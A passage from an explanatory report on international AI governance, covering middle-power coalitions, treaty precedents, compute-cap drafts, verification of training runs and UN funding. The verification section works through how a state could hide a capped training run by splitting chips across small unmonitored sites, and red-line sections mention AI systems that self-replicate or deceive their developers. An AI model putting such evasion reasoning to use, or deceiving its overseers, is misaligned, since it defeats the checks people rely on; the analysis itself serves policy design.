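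### Would a joint model speed up the race?

People who worry about AI safety have a reason to oppose Macron's idea even if it is affordable. A third group near the frontier would put more competitive pressure on the American and Chinese developers, who may respond by cutting back on testing. If the coalition published its model's weights, it would also reveal its methods to both powers and give a near-frontier model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

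Supporters could answer that chips are scarce, so other developers cannot use the ones the coalition is using. They could also argue that a public laboratory would be able to delay a release because it would have no investors to satisfy. Its researchers would learn how companies build frontier models, and could tell their governments when a developer's claims about safety are false. Countries with a model of their own would also have something to offer in talks with Washington and Beijing.

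The answer about chips is the weakest, because a large new customer also encourages manufacturers to build more factories. The answer about expertise is better, but governments could get most of that benefit from well-staffed institutes at a small fraction of the cost. The European laboratory is currently too small to cause alarm. The objection becomes serious at around $500 billion, which is also roughly the size a project needs to be to offer real independence at the frontier. A coalition could reduce the danger by staying a year or so behind the leaders and publishing weights only after the institutes had tested them. It would then have a useful model for schools and hospitals, but less bargaining power.

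### Helping more countries to test

Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. Such laws do little if nobody in the ministry can check whether companies obey them. Four out of five governing bodies in their study got their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, so their staff are mostly experts in other fields, such as telecoms or data protection.

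The institutes' network already has useful advice for such places. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little time or money start from the decision they need to inform, ask which results would change it, and begin with light tests. A Kenyan health ministry choosing a chatbot for clinics could do this in a few weeks. The ministry would decide which mistakes would rule out a purchase, have nurses write a few hundred questions in Swahili, and pay for deeper testing only if the answers looked worrying.

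Richer members could help by lending staff, sharing their testing software and paying for computing time. In return, they could learn about flaws that testers in California are unlikely to discover, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili or Tigrinya. The network could also add members. India set up an institute in 2025 but is not a member, and Kenya is still the only member from Africa or Latin America.

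Countries can do this work without permission from either power, although the United States can limit it through its control over advanced chips. It affects frontier AI less directly than the other forms of cooperation do. But more trained officials would make all of those easier, because a country that cannot run a test cannot write a useful incident report or judge whether a developer has met its conditions.

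### Do middle powers have enough in common?

Middle powers are countries with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for a middle-power alliance at Davos in January 2026, arguing that democratic middle powers could work together against the disintegration of the world order. Emerson (2026) supports the idea in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* because he thinks the United States, China and Russia are all failing the world, and he expects the EU to play a major part.

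For AI, the argument is partly about fairness. Leicht thinks that countries without their own frontier models will by default suffer the risks and get few of the benefits. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can build the testing and reporting arrangements that any later treaty would need, though they don't expect these countries to write treaties that bind frontier laboratories.

Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, argues from history that middle powers lack the shared ideology to sustain a movement. Canada's AI strategy, which names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and several European countries as partners, seems to support him. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) takes this choice of partners as evidence that middle powers agree more easily on economic advantage than on principles.

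This is a stronger argument against a grand alliance than against the practical work. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* accepts that these countries have conflicting interests but argues that small groups can still pursue particular goals together. Bahrain and Norway, for example, disagree about democracy, but both signed the Paris Call. Governments with different values can still want to be warned about a dangerous agent.

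Leicht's other criticism is harder to answer. He thinks that middle powers could never do much to constrain frontier development through their own laws, that trying is now counterproductive, and that they would do better to govern how people use AI. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. A country that does this well will be richer and harder to bully. But it will also depend more on models whose safety it cannot check, which is a reason to do the testing as well. Adaptation and testing compete for skilled people more than for money.

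In a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite, Wilkinson and others expect meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild crisis of this kind, and within five months they had led to a Security Council meeting, the Paris Call and the Commission's inquiries. None of these has yet produced a new binding duty, so a mild crisis may not be enough.

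### The landmine ban

Supporters of coalitions often point to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines. UN talks that worked by consensus had produced only limits on mines, so in October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States left the talks after the others refused its requests for exceptions, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999.

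The treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. About 40 countries stopped making them, and the legal trade almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed the number up again. But the treaty did not stop Russia, which never joined, from laying mines in Ukraine.

Most of this success came from countries giving up their own weapons. France, Britain, Italy and South Africa had all made or exported mines. Members of an AI coalition would have little comparable to give up, because almost none of them hosts a frontier AI developer.

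### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer match for an AI agreement without the United States and China. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for it at the UN, and it took effect in January 2021. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, and neither has any member of NATO. The treaty therefore binds only countries that did not have the weapons when they joined, and no country has dismantled a warhead because of it.

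The treaty has still achieved something for people the nuclear powers had neglected. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. The members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). A coalition on AI could similarly agree to compensate people harmed by foreign systems, but its members would probably also disagree about how to fund it.

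A treaty in which these countries banned the most dangerous AI systems would probably resemble the nuclear weapons ban. It would express a widely held view and perhaps embarrass the developers, but they would keep building the systems. Campaigners for the nuclear weapons ban argue that stigma works slowly. That may be true, but frontier AI changes too fast for a strategy that takes decades.

Trade is a more encouraging precedent. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, the other 11 countries kept most of the agreement, suspended 22 provisions and signed their own version 14 months later. Britain joined in 2024. The agreement survived because its members gained from access to each other's markets whether or not the United States returned. Shared tests and incident reports have the same advantage, since nine institutes that share their findings learn more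 than each would alone, even if the tenth doesn't take part.

The coalition also has a means of pressure that supporters of the landmine and nuclear weapons bans never had, because AI developers want to sell to countries without a frontier laboratory. The United States did not need to sell landmines to Norway, and no nuclear power sells warheads to Mexico, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want customers in Paris, Tokyo and São Paulo, and their investors are counting on those customers. This pressure would weaken if a few developers came to earn most of their money at home or from using their own models, so the best time to set conditions is probably while they are still competing for foreign customers.

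## Would a treaty or an international agency work, and could it be verified?

A treaty limiting the largest AI training runs could probably work if the United States and China both wanted it. So far neither has backed one. Verification, or checking that each party is keeping the agreement, is a smaller obstacle than many critics assume. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use at large data centres, so neither country could easily hide a training run on the scale of today's frontier models. But inspectors could not yet reliably tell what the chips were computing, or find a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse.

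### Guterres's framework

On 22 September 2026 Secretary-General Guterres asked the General Assembly for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two months later, in Barbados, he asked governments to develop it within a year (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). According to allAfrica, he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these tasks alone.

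The framework does not yet oblige states to do anything, because nobody has drafted it. Guterres called it "principles-based", which usually means soft law. The most important part, "independent oversight", is also the least clear. It could mean a few experts who read companies' reports, or inspectors with access to unreleased models.

The European-led call for binding safety measures, published on the day of Guterres's speech, was firmer. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing would at least require governments to pass laws.

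### The red lines campaign

A red line is something that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use AI for, whatever the benefits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began at the General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not agreed on any.

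Scientists from China and the West, speaking only for themselves, had already agreed on a list of red lines for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive their own developers.

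A red line is hard to word even when everyone agrees on its aim. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction. Whether such advice helps depends on who receives it, since a paragraph on growing viruses may be useless to a novice but valuable to a microbiologist. Governments could avoid this problem by defining the red line as a test result. For example, they could forbid the release of any model that helps novices complete a harmless laboratory task resembling a dangerous one.

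A year into the campaign, some of its organisers chose a narrower priority. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. Companies already set their own thresholds for this and judge whether they have crossed them. The three groups want governments to turn these into one common threshold, with an independent authority to check it. This would directly address one of the most worrying risks, but it would be hard to enforce because the evidence of how much research an AI system is doing is in a company's internal records and can't be gathered by satellite or electricity meter.

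### Published treaty drafts

Other proposals would limit the computing power used to train AI models. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and using more of them generally makes the model more capable. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes a worldwide cap on the number of operations used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering the cap as algorithms improve.

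The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. States that joined would have to:

- ban training runs above 10^24 operations
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24
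- find existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) in monitored buildings
- outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify
- deny chips to states outside the treaty and, if sanctions failed, disrupt their projects by other means

The last obligation seems to leave room for military force. The United States and China would form the first governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The restrictions could last for decades.

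MIRI's draft would halt the training of far more than frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as R1. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The draft is valuable mainly because it spells out what a reliable halt would require, which vaguer proposals leave out.

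### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Each government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the declaration. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the government to the Security Council. This works because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are rare, hard to make and measurable.

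Chips are the closest thing in AI to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. A frontier model needs thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. But a chip used to train a dangerous model looks exactly like one used to forecast the weather. The finished model is a file, which a thief could carry away on a portable drive and copy repeatedly.

A political difference is probably more important. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers let it into only the civilian sites they choose to offer, so it never limited the American or Soviet arsenals. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers from the start.

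American and Soviet arms control is therefore a better precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed agreements for years, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. The two sides did not accept resident inspectors until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which placed them outside a missile factory in Russia and another in Utah. Rivals can evidently accept intrusive checks, but these two took more than 40 years from the first atomic bomb to do so.

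### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American security guarantees to countries such as Germany and Japan.

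Under an AI version of the NPT, countries that accepted limits on training could receive chips and access to good models. This would appeal to most developing countries, which already ask for access at the UN. However, a promise by Kenya not to build a frontier model would prevent nothing, because Kenya was not going to build one. Only limits on the United States and China matter, and the great powers' commitments were the vaguest and least well kept part of the NPT. An AI treaty would have to begin with firm American and Chinese commitments and use access to bring in other countries.

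### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, but it cannot ground a plane. Its members enforce the standards by restricting airlines from countries that fall short. In May 2021, American regulators decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law, and the restriction ended in September 2023.

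AI developers want foreign customers too, so the same pressure could work on them. IDAIS proposes that access to global markets depend on whether a country's AI rules pass an international audit. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before selling in a market, allAfrica reports. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so a small country could cut off a model in an emergency. Her government could require one in its own contracts now, but that would not stop an AI agent operated abroad from breaking into a Barbadian bank.

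AI lacks two features that make international regulation work in aviation. A plane has to land somewhere, and officials there can turn it away, while a model can do damage without leaving the laboratory or spread as a free download. Aviation regulators also know how to test a wing, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, nobody has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

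ICAO still seems the most useful model among the existing agencies, because a few large markets could start enforcing standards before either great power agreed.

### CERN

After the Second World War, no European country could easily afford the largest accelerators, so 12 of them shared the cost of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, according to national income. CERN publishes its results, and its founding convention rules out military work. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* similarly argues that European countries should pool resources and develop more reliable models.

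Frontier AI is expensive, but private companies already pay for it because they expect to profit. They have no reason to publish their methods, and publishing how to build a dangerous model would be a mistake. A laboratory like CERN would be better suited to research on AI safety and on verification equipment, where every country gains when the results spread. It could not replace limits on development, just as CERN has never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator.

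### How long these bodies took

| | First proposed | Began | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1944 | 1947 | Compulsory safety audits of members, 1999 |
| CERN | 1949 | 1954 | First accelerator, 1957 |
| IAEA | 1953 | 1957 | Wider inspection powers, 1997 |
| NPT | 1958 | 1970 | Members made it permanent, 1995 |

Governments set up the three organisations within three to five years, but strong checks came much later. The IAEA got its wider powers only after its inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. If governments proposed an AI agency in January 2027 and kept to the IAEA's pace, it would open in the middle of 2030. UN Today argues that aviation rules developed over decades, while frontier AI allows "a few years at best".

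### What outsiders can observe

Inspectors cannot learn much from a model itself. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* explains that even developers struggle to predict what a model can do, and that methods for examining its inner workings are too immature to determine this. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN's scientific advisers therefore recommended looking at computing power, because frontier development requires it.

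Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Chip records.** Inspectors could follow chips by serial number from the factory to the data centre, as long as manufacturers cooperated.
- **Entrances.** Both sides could jointly monitor the fences and gates of a data centre so that nobody could secretly move chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as feasible in less than two years, and cites the inspections under the later American-Soviet treaty on long-range missiles.
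- **Buildings.** Satellites can photograph large sites, and infrared images show the heat they give off. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests both, along with asking the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment where they have delivered it.
- **Electricity.** A site's power use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. The estimate gets much worse if the owner mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

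### A worked example

If a treaty limited the size of training runs, inspectors could estimate how many chips and how much power a violation would need. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Dividing the total operations in a training run by this figure gives the number of chip-days it needs. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

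| Size of run | Chip-days | One way to do it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (needs approval in MIRI's draft) | 290 | 16 chips for 18 days | 22 kW |
| 10^24 operations (the most MIRI's draft allows) | 29,000 | 320 chips for 90 days | 450 kW |
| 10^26 operations (California's threshold for a frontier model) | 2.9 million | 32,000 chips for 90 days | 45 megawatts |

The largest training run in the table would be hard to hide. It uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes, so it needs a substation, heavy cooling equipment and a grid connection that leaves records. An inspector inside the building could count the racks, but could not tell by looking whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions for customers.

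The middle run, by contrast, uses 320 chips, which fit into 40 servers in about ten racks. They cost around $10 million and draw perhaps as much power as a large supermarket. Satellites would almost certainly miss them. They make up about one in 53,000 of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip to rule out such a run. The same run on newer chips would need even less space and power.

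A cheat could also spread the 320 chips over 20 sites with 16 chips each, the most MIRI's draft allows without monitoring. One such site would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but 20 of them could do it in three months if they worked together well. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but developers are getting better at splitting the work across sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a growing problem for inspections that look for large clusters.

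A limit of 10^26 would therefore be far easier to verify than one of 10^24. MIRI's researchers prefer the lower limit partly because algorithms improve. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today, and 16 chips could complete the smaller run in less than three weeks. A treaty that limited only computing power would gradually stop working, so the draft also bans research.

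### Inspections and features built into chips

Inspectors would need more than cameras to find out what chips are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one method. While a company trains a model, its chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The company later gives inspectors an account of the training that should produce those fingerprints. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on a machine they trust and see whether the fingerprints match. If that machine stayed in a locked room at the company's site, the weights would never have to leave the site.

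Redesigned chips could report roughly where they are, sign a record of what they have run, or stop working unless someone renews a licence. Inspectors would then have less to do in person. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips for tampering, which would protect trade secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines verification tools in six layers, so that a violation that gets past one may still be caught by another. The layers include chip features, separate monitoring devices, and people, because a secret project needs engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

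Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Millions of chips already in use lack the necessary features, and their owners could refuse to install updates. Nobody has shown that a chip can resist tampering by a government that has it in its own laboratory for months. Research is even harder to check because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. MIRI's researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they would ban, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

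UN Today calls verification "close to impossible", which is about right for research and small training runs but much too pessimistic for the largest runs.

### The case against a treaty

Some critics think it is too early to write binding rules, because governments could choose the wrong threshold and a treaty is slow to amend. This is a good argument against putting a fixed threshold into a treaty that every national parliament must ratify, but a weaker one against a treaty that lets a technical committee adjust it. Waiting also makes enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one.

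The danger of abuse by authoritarian states deserves more weight. A government that tracks every AI chip and interviews every researcher could use the same powers against its critics. A country that held the licence keys for chips could disable the ones another country's hospitals rely on. MIRI's researchers reply that having no treaty would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Governments could avoid much of the danger by monitoring only very large data centres and not researchers, although the treaty would then become ineffective sooner.

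A ban would also delay benefits. Dario Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic had found a molecular machine that might lead to new gene therapies, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). MIRI's draft would still allow AI systems built for one purpose, such as driving cars. But if the best medical discoveries come from general-purpose models, as some now do, this exception would preserve fewer of these benefits than it seems to.

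How much delay is acceptable depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can measure. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's researchers cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Giving up some years of medical progress looks reasonable if the chance is 10%, but it would be much harder to justify at one in 10,000, given how many people new medicines could save.

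Finally, states may cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. That treaty had no inspections, so its failure is a better argument for verification than against treaties. A treaty can also work even if some violations go undetected. The cheat with 320 chips would train a model well behind today's frontier, and the other side would have some time to find out. The danger grows as algorithms improve, so the parties would need to keep improving their checks.

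### What might change the great powers' interests

The United States has the most to lose from a limit while it leads. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A smaller lead could make the United States more willing to negotiate, since it would have less to give up. The Americans and Soviets first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

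Some of the leading companies now want limits. OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further and asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). Leading companies may also like rules that keep newcomers out, but their support still weakens the claim that limits would ruin the American industry. Meta and Nvidia still oppose a slowdown, and the White House has so far preferred a voluntary code of conduct, which a group of technology executives accepted in September.

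Domestic law could matter more. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans on superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's American bill would make the ban permanent and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The current administration would surely resist it. But a country that limited its own companies would have a strong interest in making its rivals do the same, and a treaty would be the obvious way to do that.

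The United States and China could also test verification before deciding whether they want a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to settle a dispute about whether their instruments were accurate enough. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. For AI, each government could let the other's engineers try out monitoring equipment at one civilian data centre. Neither would have to accept any limits, and both would learn whether the other could detect a violation.

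## Does the UN have the money, staff and leadership for this?

The UN can afford its scientific panel and yearly dialogue, which cost very little, but not a body that tests frontier models or inspects data centres. Its more urgent problem is that it often lacks the cash to spend what its budget allows, because many members pay late. The United States owes the most. António Guterres, who started much of the UN's work on AI, leaves on 31 December 2026, and by the end of November the Security Council had not agreed on a successor.

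### The budget and the cash shortage

The regular budget pays for the UN's offices, meetings and core staff, but not for peacekeeping or most aid. For 2026, Guterres proposed cutting spending by 15.1% and posts by 18.8%, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*. The General Assembly made a smaller cut of about 7%, to $3.45 billion, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). The cuts are part of UN80, a reform programme Guterres launched in the UN's eightieth year. Under UN80, the UN is merging payroll teams, moving staff to cheaper cities and looking for duplicated work.

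Guterres has proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, with more job cuts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The article puts this at 1.2% below the 2026 level, but that comparison must use a slightly different total, because $3.3 billion is roughly 4% less than the 2026 figure of $3.45 billion.

A budget authorizes the UN to spend money, but members have to supply the cash. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless members paid more, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Only 119 of the 193 members had paid by then, and China still owed about $430 million for the year, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Ramanathan planned to hold back other payments so that the September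 meeting of world leaders could go ahead. That month members owed more than $6.5 billion in all, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

A budget rule had made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return money it had never received. If members owed $100 and paid $80, the UN spent the $80 and the missing $20 counted as unspent. The UN then had to take $20 off members' later bills, even for those who had not paid. On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. Otherwise, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its regular budget. Ramanathan compared the change to getting a damaged boat as far as the coast. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) also warned that severe funding problems remained.

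The United States' share of the regular budget is 22%, or $767 million in 2026. Ramanathan expected the country to end the year about $1.8 billion behind if it paid nothing more. A member can lose its General Assembly vote if it falls two years behind on its dues. The $1.8 billion is more than two years of US regular dues, but the test also counts peacekeeping dues, so the United States may not reach the limit. Losing the vote would make little difference on AI, because the United States has already been heavily outvoted on the panel and would keep its Security Council veto.

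### What the AI bodies cost

Resolution 79/325 contains no cost estimate for the panel and the dialogue, and they don't appear to have a separate public budget. The best guide to their resources is the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat.

That office grew out of a smaller one under the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which had 11 positions in November 2024, two of them vacant. Guterres asked for 16 posts in the new office, at a cost of $2.7 million in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose experts vet UN budgets, objected in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). It recommended starting with six posts, all transferred from the old office, until the UN had worked out which of its existing groups already coordinated digital work.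 If the Assembly settled somewhere between the request and the advice, the new office began with 6 to 16 regular posts, plus any that donors paid for. Its staff also work on internet access, data and the rest of the Global Digital Compact.

The British government gave its AI Security Institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Over the three or four years the review covers, that is very roughly $80 million to $105 million a year, more than 20 times what Guterres requested for the whole UN office. The institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the British technology department. The panel needs much less money because its members review other people's research, but this means a government that doubts a developer's safety claims can't ask the UN to test the model.

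The panel's direct costs are small. The budget experts' report includes $156,900 to bring 48 delegates from developing countries to a UN working group on data, or about $3,300 each. At that rate, bringing all 40 panel members to a meeting would cost about $130,000.

The resolution doesn't mention pay for the panel's members, who presumably live on their main jobs. This saves money but favours people whose employers can spare them. A lecturer in Dakar with a full teaching load would find it harder to fit in the panel's frequent online meetings than someone whose company wants a seat on the panel. Paying each of the 40 members $500 a day for 60 days a year would cost $1.2 million, less than 0.04% of the UN's regular budget.

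### Money from donors

If the regular budget does not pay for this work, donors like those who funded the technology envoy's office might. The office raised $5.3 million between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave 34% of this, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that supports AI and data projects, gave 28%. Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the Gates Foundation gave smaller amounts. No AI company is listed as a donor.

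That could change. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the panel's work, which could mean evidence, money or both. OpenAI or Google could easily give a million dollars, which would be a large sum for the panel. Even if the company never asked for changes to a report, staff who hoped for another grant might find it easier to organise a brief on AI in farming than one on a recent accident involving their donor's AI.

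The disclosure rules for donors and members give the panel some protection against this. But the resolution does not limit how much one donor may give, bar AI developers from donating, or stop donors from choosing what their money pays for. The UN could close these gaps by pooling all donations, capping each donor's share, and refusing money from companies whose products the panel assesses.

Relying on governments alone is also risky. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and its secretariat has had trouble raising enough. The IPCC reports that the secretariat has cut staff travel and frozen a vacant junior post. Paying for a few permanent posts from the UN's regular budget would be safer, because every member contributes to it by a fixed formula. The American share of the $3.4 million requested for the digital office in 2026 was about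 $756,000, so the United States could not cripple the office by withholding that share alone. The UN's general cash shortage could still delay hiring and travel.

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, told the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donor money and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates. Partly for this reason, governments did not want the digital office to run the panel's secretariat alone. Sharing the work makes it harder for any one agency to steer the panel, but the panel may then not be anyone's main job.

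### American withdrawals from UN bodies

The United States will leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of December 2026, and the agency will lose about 8% of its budget. It will have less money for its readiness assessments and for its part in the panel's secretariat. American officials will also lose their say in any revision of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

Besides withdrawing from UNESCO, the United States left the World Health Organization, which publishes guidance on AI in medicine, in January 2026. That month Trump ordered his government to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN. They include the United Nations University, whose staff helped edit the panel's first report, and UNCTAD, the trade and development body that supports the UN's working group on data.

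For AI, these departures probably remove more expertise than money. The regular budget pays for much of UNCTAD's work, and the United States still owes its share of that budget whether or not its diplomats attend. But American officials, who know the leading AI companies better than most of their foreign colleagues do, will no longer join these bodies' discussions of AI. American researchers can still take part, and the panel's two American members serve as individuals.

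The ITU, the UN agency that does most of the technical work on AI standards, was not on Trump's list of organizations to leave, so the United States has stayed in it. American companies need the frequencies and satellite orbits the ITU allocates, and in 2022 its members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to lead it.

### The next Secretary-General

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. In informal polls, each Council member marks every candidate as encouraged, discouraged or neither.

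In the Security Council's tenth straw poll for secretary-general, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two permanent members opposed her, which would block her unless they change their minds. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each had eight votes in favour, one short of the nine needed. The American ambassador had already called on candidates without enough support to step aside, according to *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026).

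Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, runs UNCTAD. In its 2025 report on technology, UNCTAD warned that a few countries and companies could capture most of AI's benefits, and Grynspan called for countries to create a global AI framework together. This suggests that she would continue the UN's work on AI but put access for poorer countries first. Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, heads the International Atomic Energy Agency and would know from experience what an inspectorate needs. The winner will need American consent, so the candidates have a reason to say little about binding rules for AI.

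The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a successor to Guterres (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). When the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie in 1950, the General Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. A similar extension for Guterres would keep the office running, but he would have little chance of persuading the great powers to negotiate on AI.

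The Assembly created the panel and the dialogue, so they do not depend on Guterres. The proposed global fund and the AI Risk Management Framework depend more on him. He gave governments a year to develop the framework but will leave office a few weeks into it, and his successor has no duty to pursue the framework. The new Secretary-General will also choose who runs the digital office and, if the Assembly renews the panel, recommend its next 40 members.

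### What the UN could pay for

According to the budget documents, the 16 posts that Guterres requested would have cost $3.1 million in 2026, or about $196,000 each. At that rate, a new office of ten people would cost roughly $2 million a year.

| Task | Rough cost | Affordable now? |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's reports and briefs | $130,000 for each meeting in person, plus existing staff | Yes |
| A two-day dialogue each year | Mostly rooms, interpreters and existing staff | Yes |
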